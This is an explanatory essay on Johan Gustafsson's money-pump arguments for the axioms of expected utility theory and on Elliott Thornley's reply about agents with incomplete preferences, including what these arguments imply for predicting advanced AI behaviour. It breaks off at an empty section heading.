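# Johan Gustafsson's Money-Pump Arguments and What They Imply for AI Agents

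## What a money-pump argument is and what Gustafsson set out to show

A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that preferences are irrational if they leave an agent open to such a series. They mostly target preferences that violate expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) tries to defend the whole theory this way, and writers on AI alignment have used similar arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave.

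Expected utility theory concerns preferences over prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome is a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. An agent conforms to the theory if there is some function u, giving each outcome o a number, such that the agent finds prospect X at least as preferred as prospect Y exactly when

Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o),

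where p_X(o) is the probability of o in X. In words, the agent's preferences follow the probability-weighted average of u. The agent need not have any such function in mind. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms about preference guarantee that the function exists, and Gustafsson's aim is to show that rationality requires all four. For completeness, transitivity and independence he offers money-pump arguments. For continuity he finds only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument".

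### The four axioms

Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the agent finds at least one at least as preferred as the other. Gustafsson's example of a violation is someone choosing between an apple and an orange who prefers neither but is not indifferent, because the two are good in such different ways. This person has a preferential gap. A gap differs in practice from indifference when one option gets slightly worse. A souring of a prospect X, written X⁻, is a version of X that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. If the apple now costs a cent, someone who was indifferent will take the orange, while someone with a gap may still have no preference. Gustafsson includes this insensitivity to some sourings in his definition of a gap. Without that requirement, Completeness would have no practical content, since an agent that replaced all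 its indifferences with gaps would be no easier to exploit.

For Gustafsson, a preference is a disposition to rank options in a certain way if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. Merely not having thought about two options is therefore not a gap in one's preferences.

Transitivity requires that if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z. Someone who likes sweet coffee may be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but able to taste the difference between one and three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one, which violates transitivity. Her strict preferences don't yet form a cycle, but they would if she also wanted to cut down on sugar and so preferred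 the less sugary cup whenever she could taste no difference. She would then prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Cycles like this are the classic target of money-pump arguments, and Gustafsson begins with them.

Independence requires that an agent's preference between two prospects stay the same when the same chance of a third prospect is mixed into both. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Mixing a one-in-three chance of nothing into each side of the first pair produces the second pair, because it reduces the chance of $1 million from certainty to two in three and the chance of $3 million from one in two to one in three. The person's preference reverses between the two pairs, which violates Independence.

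Continuity requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z, weighted heavily enough towards X, is better than Y, and some gamble weighted heavily enough towards Z is worse than Y. Someone violates it if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no chance of death for the sake of the extra bar. Suppose this person holds a gamble that gives two candy bars with probability q and death otherwise. They would pay some fixed small sum to swap it for two candy bars outright, however close q came to 1. An exploiter could then collect the sum for a change that would almost certainly make no difference, though it still might. Gustafsson concedes that a ban on this near-exploitation may be less plausible than a ban on certain exploitation. He finds the argument compelling for agents with no rationally allowed infinite differences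 in preference. This is a serious limit, since one natural reading of the candy-bar case is that death is infinitely worse.

### The dean's three contracts

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) told the original money-pump story in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and credited it to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the extra prestige outweighs the $500 difference in pay. But he prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference outweighs the prestige. The department head then sells him one swap after another for $25 each.

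In Gustafsson's retelling, the department head is a dean with three contracts. The professor, Mr. S., holds contract A, the full professorship. He pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, the assistant professorship, another $20 to exchange C for B, the associate professorship, and a last $20 to exchange B for A. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer. Davidson and colleagues cared less about the lost money than about the fact that Mr. S. has no rational choice, because whichever job he picks, he prefers another.

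The professor loses his $60 because he treats each offer as if it were the last. His loss counts against his preferences only if he knows what the dean has planned, since it isn't irrational to lose to someone who knows more. If he does know, he can use backward induction, predicting his own later choices and taking them into account now. At the final offer he would pay to get A back, since he prefers A to B even at that price. Accepting the middle offer would therefore leave him with A and $60 down, while refusing it would leave him with C and $20 down. He prefers the second outcome, so he would refuse. The opening offer is therefore a choice between keeping A and getting C for $20. He pays the $20, because he prefers C to A even at that price, and then stops trading.

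Foresight had become the prevailing reply to money pumps, and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), recalled having defended that reply himself before he found a pump that works even on agents with foresight. His exploiter makes offers over three rounds, and if the agent refuses one, the exploiter repeats it in the next round. In the last round the agent accepts whatever it is offered, because no more offers follow. Knowing this, the agent sees that refusing in an earlier round would only leave it one step further back in its cycle of preferences, with something it likes less. So it accepts every time and ends up paying for A.

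The argument needs a strong assumption about what this agent believes about itself. Suppose the agent expects that it would blunder and end up with C if it accepted the opening offer, but would trade sensibly and end up with B if it refused. It prefers B to C, so it refuses and avoids the pump. This expectation is coherent. Given the expectation, accepting would be irrational, so the agent expects to blunder only after an irrational move. To rule the expectation out, one must assume that the agent would stay rational, and keep trusting its own rationality, even after an irrational move had given it grounds for doubt.

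### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed the assumption by changing the order of the offers. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would still prefer A to B if A cost a cent. It starts with A. The exploiter has three offers to make, in this order: to let the agent keep A for one cent, to swap A for B, and to swap A for C. If the agent accepts an offer, the exploiter makes no more. If it refuses all three, it keeps A without paying. The agent knows all of this and reasons backward from the last offer.

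| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | Accepts, preferring C to A |
| Second | B | C, by its own prediction | Accepts, preferring B to C |
| First | A minus one cent | B, by its own prediction | Accepts, preferring A minus one cent to B |

So it hands over a cent at the start for something it could have kept by saying no three times.

At every point in this pump, backward induction prescribes a move that ends the dealings. This allows a proof that assumes much less. It requires only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to stay rational, at points it can reach without having acted irrationally, so it doesn't depend on what the agent would do after a mistake. If refusing both of the first two offers were rational, the agent would reach the third offer without having acted irrationally and would take C. Refusing the second offer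 would then amount to choosing C over B, which is irrational given the agent's preferences, so refusing both offers can't be rational. If refusing the first offer were rational, the agent would reach the second without having acted irrationally and, since refusing again would be irrational, would take B. Refusing the first offer would then amount to choosing B over A minus a cent, which is also irrational. The agent's only rational move is therefore to pay the cent at the first offer.

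The agent can lose much more than a cent. If it will always pay one more cent for the next step up its preference cycle, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can construct a longer series that starts with an offer to keep A for $1,000,000.02, and the same reasoning leads the agent to pay.

### From exploitation to irrationality

The 2020 paper argues only that the agents can be exploited and leaves open whether this shows any irrationality. Rabinowicz had earlier doubted that it does. He argued that we can judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its results, and that the two judgments can differ. Someone who expects to be brainwashed has good reason not to defer to their future opinions, yet a bookmaker can offer them bets, before and after the brainwashing, that together guarantee a loss. The comparison is good but inexact, because the brainwashed person's opinions change between bets, while the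 agents in these pumps keep the same preferences throughout and still lose.

Gustafsson uses three principles to infer irrationality from exploitation, and his pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence all rely on them. Under one of these, the Principle of Unexploitability, a rational agent that knows the offers ahead does not follow a plan that leads to a souring of X when it could have had X by refusing every offer. He regards this as the main assumption of money-pump arguments. It rules out paying for what one could have kept, but not passing up a gain.

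Decision-Tree Separability holds that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, not on options it has already passed up. This is why the agent at the third offer in the Upfront Money Pump compares only A with C. Under the principle, the agent may remember everything, but its memories give it no reason to choose differently among the options that remain. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* mistakes this for the claim that agents have no memory. Defenders of resolute choice, the policy of sticking to an adopted plan even where one would otherwise have chosen differently, dispute the principle, and much of the argument over incomplete preferences depends on whether they are right.

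According to the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, preferences that force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation are irrational in all situations. Gustafsson accepts this because he thinks there is no rational luck, meaning that whether an agent is rational should not depend on whether it happens to meet a crooked dean. The rarity of such deans is therefore no objection to his argument. He also isn't arguing that cyclic preferences are likely to harm the agent who has them. Anyone who wants to use these arguments to predict how AI systems will behave has to take that limit into account.

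The money pump for cyclic preferences also needs a smaller premise, that an agent that prefers X to Y does so by some margin and so would give up something to get X instead of Y. Otherwise an agent could avoid exploitation by never paying for anything.

### Redescribing the outcomes

An agent might try to escape the money pump by distinguishing outcomes more finely. It could say that it prefers A minus a cent to B, but that it prefers B to A minus a cent when it could have had A, which is what the exploiter is offering. So it turns down the first offer, and its preferences, properly described, contain no cycle.

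Some redescriptions of outcomes are fair. Gustafsson borrows a case from the philosopher John Broome in which someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences aren't really cyclic, because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. Staying at home is therefore a different outcome in each case, and a person may rationally care about the difference. But without a limit on redescription, any sequence of choices would satisfy the axioms. Gustafsson limits it by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

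Gustafsson thinks it is not rational to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped, because the free A is a sunk cost. That is persuasive once A is gone, but at the first offer of the Upfront Money Pump the agent still holds A. He replies that once the agent refuses that offer, nobody can pump it any more, so it will follow its ordinary preferences and trade A for B. The agent can predict this at the start, so it should already regard A as lost.

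The argument for acyclicity looks most open to objection here. A person who hates being taken for a fool, and would give up something to avoid it, is not obviously confused. Calling that preference irrational limits what people may want, and Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which sets no such limits.

### Endless offers

Money-pump arguments might also prove too much. Suppose an agent has A, and an exploiter offers to improve it by a dollar, then by another dollar, and so on without end. The agent can stop at any point and keep its gains, but if it accepts every offer, it must return them all and pay a dollar. Each offer looks worth accepting, so even an agent with impeccable preferences seems bound to lose a dollar.

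Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require an agent with foresight to accept every offer. If it did, the agent would predict at the first offer that accepting leads to a loss, and would refuse. A similar argument shows that rationality does not even permit accepting every offer, provided that an agent should avoid any option that could rationally lead to an outcome worse than every outcome the alternative could rationally lead to.

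It is harder to say what the agent should do instead, and Gustafsson only sketches an answer, which is that it should walk away with A. Stopping at some large number of dollars would be arbitrary, because the agent would have no more reason to stop there than one step earlier. The result is still uncomfortable, since an agent that did stop at the thousandth dollar would leave richer and unexploited. Gustafsson accepts that agents in this predicament forgo a sure gain whatever they do. He concludes that only paying for what one could have kept, not forgoing a sure gain, can be a sign of irrationality.

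Gustafsson applies this standard to finite cases too. John Cantwell has a simpler scheme against cyclic preferences, in which every route ends with the agent paying for something it could have had for free. Gustafsson does not rely on it because an agent that starts with A might end up with a soured C, which it prefers to A, and it is then hard to say that anyone has exploited the agent.

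## The argument for completeness, and which other axioms depend on it

An agent with cyclic preferences loses money because, at the crucial offer, it prefers the option that leads to the loss. An agent with a preferential gap is harder to exploit. If the gap is between an apple and an orange, the agent has no preference either way, so it need not choose the one that suits the exploiter. Gustafsson has to find offers where it must choose that option anyway. His arguments for transitivity, the strong form of independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they also depend on whether he succeeds.

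### A pump that only permits a loss

Suppose the agent holds an apple (A) and has a gap between the apple and an orange (B). The gap remains after a small souring, so the agent also has no preference between the orange and the apple with one cent less (A⁻). An exploiter offers to swap the apple for the orange. If the agent accepts, the exploiter offers to return the apple for the orange and one cent. Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang (1997).

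An agent that accepts both offers has paid a cent for its own apple, and neither swap went against its preferences. But it could just as well keep the orange, in which case it has only swapped one fruit for another and is no worse off. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. This one is non-forcing, so it is an implausible way to exploit anyone. The economist Peter Hammond devised a version in which both of the agent's opening moves lead to a point where it may pay for something it could have had for free, but there too it may make a harmless swap instead.

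### Deriving a rule of precaution

Gustafsson still thinks that an agent that accepts both offers has acted irrationally. He argues that its mistake must have been swapping the apple for the orange. Paying for the apple afterwards can't have been the mistake, because by then the free apple was out of reach and the agent had no preference between the remaining options. He concludes that the swap is irrational even if the agent then keeps the orange, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does later.

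He calls the general rule Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent can take X now or go on to a choice between X⁻ and Y, where it prefers X to X⁻ and doesn't prefer Y to X⁻. If the agent knows this, the rule requires it to take X. In other words, it should not enter a later choice that might leave it worse off and cannot leave it better off. The derivation has four premises:

- Decision-Tree Separability, under which only the options still within reach bear on what it is rational to choose.
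- The Irrationality of Single Sourings, which condemns passing up X and then choosing X⁻.
- The Principle of Rational Decomposition, under which an irrational sequence of choices contains at least one irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are themselves irrational.
- The Principle of Future-Choice Independence, under which the rationality of a choice doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. It may still depend on what the agent expects to choose.

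An agent that follows the rule avoids the Single-Souring Money Pump because it never gives up the apple, but the same caution exposes it to another scheme.

### The Precaution Money Pump

The agent again holds the apple. The exploiter makes up to four offers, in this order: keep the apple and pay one cent (A⁻), keep the apple and pay two cents (A⁼), swap the apple for the orange (B), or swap the apple for the orange and pay one cent (B⁻). If the agent accepts an offer, the offers stop. If it refuses all four, it keeps the apple for free. Its gap is wide enough that it has no preference between getting the orange for free and keeping the apple for two cents, or between keeping the apple for free and getting the orange for one cent.

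| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | B⁻ | A | Either, having no preference |
| Third | B | A or B⁻ | Accepts, since refusing might leave it with B⁻ and could not bring anything it prefers to B |
| Second | A⁼ | B, by its own prediction | Either, having no preference |
| First | A⁻ | A⁼ or B | Accepts, since refusing might leave it with A⁼ and could not bring anything it prefers to A⁻ |

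So the agent pays a cent at the start for an apple it could have kept by saying no four times. This pump is forcing because of the rule of precaution.

As with the Upfront Money Pump, the argument works even if the agent wouldn't trust itself after a mistake. Suppose it could rationally refuse to pay one cent. If it could then also rationally refuse to pay two cents, it would take the orange when offered. Refusing to pay one cent could therefore lead to either the apple minus two cents or the orange, and precaution forbids that. If it could not rationally refuse to pay two cents, it would pay them, and paying one cent would have been better. Refusing to pay one cent is therefore irrational in both cases. If the agent's preferences also withstand small differences in money, Gustafsson can add earlier rounds until the agent pays a large sum at the outset.

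### Which premises are open to challenge

The argument also uses the premises of the pump for cyclic preferences, such as the Principle of Unexploitability and the principle that preferences are irrational if they force a failure in even one possible situation. It adds the assumption that if a gap survives a small souring of the apple, it also survives some small souring of the orange. Gustafsson reasons that a gap reflects perplexity about how two things compare, and that this perplexity should work in both directions. One possible exception is someone who can't compare existing with never having existed, because it is hard to see how never having existed could be made slightly worse. He excludes this case by limiting the theory to outcomes that an agent could face in some decision.

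The result depends on too many premises to be a theorem. The forum post *There are no coherence theorems* makes this point about money-pump arguments in general, which need substantive assumptions that may be false to establish their conclusions.

The rule of precaution looks least plausible when the agent is sure what it will do. Suppose it has a habit of settling such choices by keeping what it has. It then knows that it can refuse all four offers and keep the apple, so it seems to have no reason to pay a cent to guard against its own later choices. Gustafsson replies that the derivation of the rule assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs, so the premises should be no less plausible when the agent is certain. The habit would block the argument only if breaking the habit were irrational, and Decision-Tree Separability rules that out.

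This reply leaves the premises themselves in doubt. If an agent has good reason to be certain that it will keep the orange, then swapping the apple for the orange looks like an ordinary choice between two fruits it can't rank. If it then pays to get the apple back, one could say that it was wrong about what it would do, and that neither choice was irrational at the time.

Rabinowicz has proposed a case of this kind against Rational Decomposition. His agent is undecided between two rankings, one with the orange at the top and one with the orange at the bottom. The first supports giving up the apple for the orange, the second supports paying a cent to get the apple back, and both place the free apple above the one-cent apple. If the agent wrongly expects to keep the orange, each swap is defensible on its own, but making both is not. Gustafsson answers that a ban on making both swaps would have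 no practical point, since it would never steer the agent away from completing the pair. A critic can accept this and conclude that the pair was unlucky rather than irrational. In 2016 Gustafsson held that giving up the apple is irrational if the agent goes on to pay for it and permissible if the agent keeps the orange. He now rejects that view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on the future.

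The Irrationality of Single Sourings is also broader than the ban on paying for what one could have kept. At the third offer, the agent takes the orange to avoid ending up with the one-cent orange. It never held the orange, so that outcome would be a missed bargain. Yet Gustafsson denies, in discussing endless offers, that forgoing a sure gain is a sign of irrationality. The two positions are consistent because the premise covers only a narrow two-step choice, but anyone persuaded by his treatment of endless offers has some reason to hesitate to accept the premise.

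The argument for completeness depends more on Decision-Tree Separability than the argument against cycles does. Gustafsson grants that if rationality required agents to follow an adopted plan whenever they don't prefer to depart from it, the Precaution Money Pump would fail but the Upfront Money Pump would still work. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes escaping the pump by never choosing an option worse than one already turned down, which also makes choices depend on past options.

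Gustafsson has since written another paper, *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*, for *Theory and Decision*. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, cite it alongside the book in support of completeness and transitivity.

### Two routes to transitivity

Completeness and acyclicity exclude only some violations of transitivity. For example, the coffee drinker who cares only about taste violates transitivity with two indifferences and one strict preference, so her preferences are still complete and acyclic. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on her, because she can refuse every offer without choosing a cup she likes less.

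Gustafsson can turn her indifferences into strict preferences by adding small prices. Suppose one lump is free, two lumps cost a cent, and three cost two cents. She prefers one lump to two, because she can't taste the difference and one lump is cheaper. For the same reason, she prefers two lumps to three. But she prefers three lumps to one if the prices are small enough. Her preferences now form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump applies.

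This argument assumes that any souring breaks an indifference. That assumption is a special case of transitivity, and it has an apparent counter-example. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar, while still preferring Boston for free to Boston for a dollar. Gustafsson concedes that using the assumption to call this traveller irrational would beg the question. He replies that an indifference that survives sourings has the same fault as a preferential gap, so a version of the Precaution Money Pump works against the traveller. This reply relies on the same rule of precaution as the argument for completeness, so it is only as good as that argument.

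His other argument, which he first published in 2010, avoids sourings at this step. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, and finds B at least as preferred as C and C at least as preferred as A. Exactly one of three events will happen, each with positive probability, and three gambles pay out as follows.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | B | C | A |
| G3 | C | A | B |

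In every event, G1's outcome is at least as preferred as G2's, and in event 1 it is strictly preferred, because G1 gives A and G2 gives B. The same relation holds between G2 and G3, with the strict preference in event 3, and between G3 and G1, with the strict preference in event 2. If an agent must prefer a gamble whose outcome is at least as preferred in every event and strictly preferred in some event, it has cyclic preferences, since it prefers G1 to G2, G2 to G3 and G3 to G1.

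The Austin and Boston case is not a counter-example to this dominance principle, so the argument doesn't beg the question against the traveller. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, objected that the argument needs a strong form of dominance, when only a weak form is universally accepted. Gustafsson sees a related problem. The principle resembles independence, and he later uses transitivity to argue for independence, so he may seem to partly assume what he wants to prove. To avoid this, he rebuts the best-known counter-examples to the principle without using transitivity.

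Neither argument removes the need for completeness. An agent may find A at least as preferred as B, and B at least as preferred as C, but have a gap between A and C. This violates transitivity without producing a cycle, and only completeness excludes it. Gustafsson had already argued in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) that the money pump for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences, but works if rationality requires complete ones, even where they are indeterminate. Without completeness, both arguments still support a weaker requirement called strong acyclicity, which says that if an agent finds each prospect in a chain at least as preferred as the next, it must not strictly prefer the last to the first.

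### Allais preferences and independence

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. It involves four lotteries, which Gustafsson restates in dollars.

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

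Many people prefer L1 to L2 because L1 makes them rich for certain, but prefer L4 to L3 because neither is safe and L4 has the bigger prize. The two pairs differ only in the 89% column, which is the same within each pair, so under independence anyone who prefers L1 to L2 should also prefer L3 to L4. Risk-weighted theories of choice, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's, are designed to allow the pattern many people show.

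In Gustafsson's pump, the agent holds a ticket that will become L3 if a fair coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, the exploiter will offer to swap L3 for L4, or L2 for L1, for a fee of, say, two dollars. The agent would accept in either case. Before the toss, the exploiter offers to call off the later swap for one dollar. The ticket as it stands gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The later swap would leave these chances unchanged but cost the agent two dollars. So the agent pays one dollar to call it off, when it could have kept the ticket for free by refusing every offer.

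This argument doesn't assume completeness, transitivity, or a rule of precaution. It does assume that the agent prefers a gamble to one that offers the same chances of slightly worse versions of its outcomes, but Buchak accepts an even stronger dominance principle. Defenders of Allais preferences therefore do better to reject Decision-Tree Separability, and Buchak does appeal to resolute choice.

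The argument for a weak version of independence doesn't need completeness either. This version says that an agent that prefers X to Y must not prefer a mixture of Y with some third prospect to the same mixture of X. The person in the earlier example violates it, because they prefer $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose they hold the one-in-three chance of $3 million, in the form of a two-in-three chance of getting an even chance of $3 million. If they get the even chance, the exploiter will offer them $1 million for it, and they will accept. They can foresee this, so they know that holding on amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they like less than the original gamble. They therefore pay a small sum at the start to keep the original gamble without the later offer,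 though they could have kept it for free by refusing both this deal and the later $1 million.

Expected utility theory needs the strong version of independence, under which an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer the mixture of X to the mixture of Y. An agent also violates this version if it prefers X to Y but is indifferent between the mixtures or has a preferential gap between them. Gustafsson uses transitivity and a further dominance principle to show that the indifference leads to a violation of the weak version. Only completeness excludes the gap. He has also proved that the weak version can't replace the strong one, even alongside the other three axioms.

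### What is left without completeness

Gustafsson's argument for continuity relies on all the other axioms. In the candy-bar case, someone might have a preferential gap between one bar and every gamble between two bars and death. That violates continuity, and Gustafsson relies on completeness to exclude it. If preferences are complete, his only argument for continuity is the one from near-exploitation, and no ordinary money pump could replace it. He points to stochastic leximin, a rule that gives absolute priority to avoiding the worst outcomes. It satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity, and no pump can force a sure loss on an agent that follows it.

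| Requirement | Does the argument need completeness? | What only completeness excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclicity and strong acyclicity | No | – |
| Weak independence | No | – |
| Ban on Allais preferences | No | – |
| Transitivity | Yes | A gap between the two ends of a chain |
| Strong independence | Yes | A gap between two mixtures |
| Continuity | Yes | A gap between a sure prospect and every gamble |

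If the Precaution Money Pump fails, an agent may keep its preferential gaps, but cyclic or Allais preferences would still expose it to a money pump that doesn't depend on a rule of precaution. This constraint is substantial but much weaker than expected utility theory.

Completeness also matters for money pumps against ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers to bet on known odds. For example, it would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on extraterrestrial life existing, and would also rather bet on tails than against extraterrestrial life. Gustafsson's book extends the Allais pump to these preferences, but that argument assigns a probability to the uncertain event, and an ambiguity-averse agent may not have one. Elga and Gustafsson avoid the need for a probability by assuming that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

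In their argument, the agent will learn whether the two questions have matching answers (heads and extraterrestrials, or tails and no extraterrestrials). If they match, betting on extraterrestrials is the same as betting on heads. If they don't, it is the same as betting on tails. By completeness, an agent that learns of a mismatch must rank a bet on tails at least as high as a bet on heads, or the reverse. If it ranks tails at least as high, then it will rank the bet on extraterrestrials at least as high as the bet on heads whatever it learns, although it now prefers heads. If it ranks heads at least as high, its preference for tails over the bet against extraterrestrials reverses in the same way. An exploiter can start the agent with a slightly worse version of the bet it now prefers and offer the other bet after it learns whether the answers match. The agent foresees that it would then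 switch, so it pays at the start to avoid the later choice.

This pump works against agents with complete preferences, who are immune to the Precaution Money Pump. But Elga and Gustafsson rely on the earlier arguments for completeness against theories that connect ambiguity with incomplete preferences, such as those of Isaac Levi and Truman Bewley.

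## Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid exploitation?

The Precaution Money Pump depends on the possibility that, at the fourth offer, an agent that has refused a free orange will take one that costs a cent. Thornley's 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a policy that rules this out. Under this policy, an agent that has turned down some option X never chooses anything it strictly disprefers to X. The agent keeps its gap between apples and oranges and may still swap one for the other.

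### The policy applied to the four offers

The agent holds the apple (A) and reasons backward from the last offer, as before.

| Offer | Its choice | Already turned down | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | B⁻, or keep A | A⁻, A⁼, B | Keeps A, since B⁻ is worse than B |
| Third | B, or go on and keep A | A⁻, A⁼ | Either, having no preference |
| Second | A⁼, or go on to A or B | A⁻ | Refuses, since A⁼ is worse than A⁻ |
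| First | A⁻, or go on to A or B | Nothing | Refuses, since going on may bring A and can't bring anything worse than A⁻ |

So the agent ends up with a free apple or a free orange, without ever choosing an option over one it strictly prefers.

Taken literally, though, the policy doesn't determine how the agent responds to the first offer, because the agent hasn't turned anything down yet. If it were sure that it would later take the orange, it would have no preference between continuing and paying a cent for the apple now, so it might pay. To rule this out, the agent must also compare the one-cent apple with everything it could still plan to get, including the free apple. Thornley himself argues that the policy undermines the rule of precaution, so that nothing compels the agent to pay. This stops the pump from being forcing, but it doesn't establish his claim that the agent is immune to all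 pumps for completeness.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth had suggested the simpler policy of trading only for something one strictly prefers to what one has. His agent keeps the apple through all four offers. But suppose someone offers to swap the apple for an orange and then the orange for an apple and a cent. Thornley points out that Wentworth's agent refuses the first swap and misses a cent it could have had for certain.

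Thornley also gives a short proof that his policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the offers in advance, and that it uses backward induction. Suppose the agent turns down X and reaches a choice between Y and Z. It would have kept X if it preferred X to both. The policy could force it to act against a preference only if it preferred X to Y, so that the policy excluded Y, and also preferred Y to Z, the only option left. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer X to Z as well, so it would have kept X and never reached this choice. The same reasoning works for longer series of offers.

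The proof doesn't cover chance events. Suppose the agent turns down $50 for a coin toss that pays $200 on heads and offers a choice between $10 and nothing on tails. If the coin lands tails, both options are worse than the $50, so the policy forbids both, although the gamble may have been sensible. An agent that faces risk therefore needs a rule that compares whole plans. The proof also assumes transitivity, but this is less of a problem. Gustafsson's arguments don't establish transitivity without completeness, but Thornley only has to show that some agents with incomplete preferences are safe, so he can choose agents whose strict preferences are transitive.

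### Gustafsson's reply

In the comments under Thornley's post, Gustafsson wrote that the policy was not new and identified it with what his book calls the Conservative Approach to resolute choice. On that approach, an agent that has adopted a plan follows it as long as it doesn't prefer not to. The match isn't exact, because Thornley's agent needs no plan. It could refuse the second offer intending to keep the apple, and then take the orange. But on both views, what an agent did earlier can rule out an option that its present preferences allow.

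The book rejects five other forms of resolute choice:

- On the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent follows its plan even when it prefers not to, which Gustafsson considers irrational.
- On the Revision Approach, it changes its preferences to fit the plan, which suggests that the original preferences were at fault.
- On the Constraint Approach, adopting a plan makes it unable to deviate, which he finds implausible as an account of ability.
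- On the Second-Order Approach, it has a higher-level preference for steadfastness, which he says its ordinary preferences should already include.
- On the Fine-Grained Approach, it treats having kept to the plan as part of the outcome, which he thinks is irrational to care about for its own sake.

The Conservative Approach avoids the first of these objections because it never requires the agent to act against a preference. Gustafsson instead questions why deviating from the plan would be irrational. Suppose the agent planned to keep the apple and has reached the fourth offer, where it can keep the apple or take the one-cent orange. It never preferred the apple to the one-cent orange. Presumably its only reason for not planning to take the one-cent orange was that it could have had a free one. That reason no longer applies because the free orange is gone. Taking the one-cent orange would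 make the earlier refusal look irrational, but Gustafsson denies that this affects what is rational now.

Gustafsson makes a similar point against forward induction, which is reasoning that assumes one's earlier choices were rational. An agent that has swapped the apple for the orange might argue that it must now keep the orange, because paying to get the apple back would show that the swap was a mistake. Gustafsson replies that the free apple is by then a sunk cost, and he used the same reasoning in his comments to Thornley.

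This is persuasive up to a point, but Thornley's agent doesn't need to think the orange is better than the one-cent apple. It has no preference between them and must pick one somehow. Decision-Tree Separability allows it to keep the orange, since the principle implies only that taking the one-cent apple would not be irrational.

So Gustafsson's derivation depends on whether rationality requires the policy or merely permits it. If it merely permits the policy, an agent at the fourth offer could still rationally take the one-cent orange. The rule of precaution then applies at the third offer, and Gustafsson can derive that the agent should pay a cent at the first. If rationality requires the policy, the agent can't rationally take the one-cent orange, and the derivation fails. But then options the agent has passed up affect what it is rational to choose, which violates separability.

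Thornley doesn't need to show that rationality requires the policy, because he is arguing against a prediction about AI. He says the prediction follows only if Decision-Tree Separability is true as a claim about behaviour, so that advanced artificial agents are disposed to choose without regard to options they can no longer reach. He finds this easy to doubt, since an agent might follow his policy. Gustafsson answered that he didn't see why consequentialism, which he takes to imply separability, should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. That is a reasonable answer about what such agents ought to do, but it gives little evidence about how they will behave.

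The rule of precaution looks odd when probabilities are involved, even as a requirement of rationality. Suppose the agent is at the third offer and thinks that, if it refuses the free orange, it will almost certainly keep the apple but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the one-cent orange instead. Precaution requires it to take the free orange. Yet the agent can't rank an apple against an orange, and it is hard to see why a tiny chance of a slightly more expensive orange should determine which one it must choose.

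Gustafsson's other objection is to the motive for the policy. Thornley recommends it because it never goes against the agent's preferences and protects the agent from money pumps. Gustafsson points out that protection alone can't support the policy, because complete preferences protect an agent too. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that the threat of exploitation makes the policy a requirement of rationality. It is a weaker defense of the money-pump argument. That argument was supposed to show that incomplete preferences lead to a loss, and an agent with incomplete preferences that follows the policy and loses nothing is a counterexample unless something else is wrong with how it chooses.

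### Petersen's choice rule

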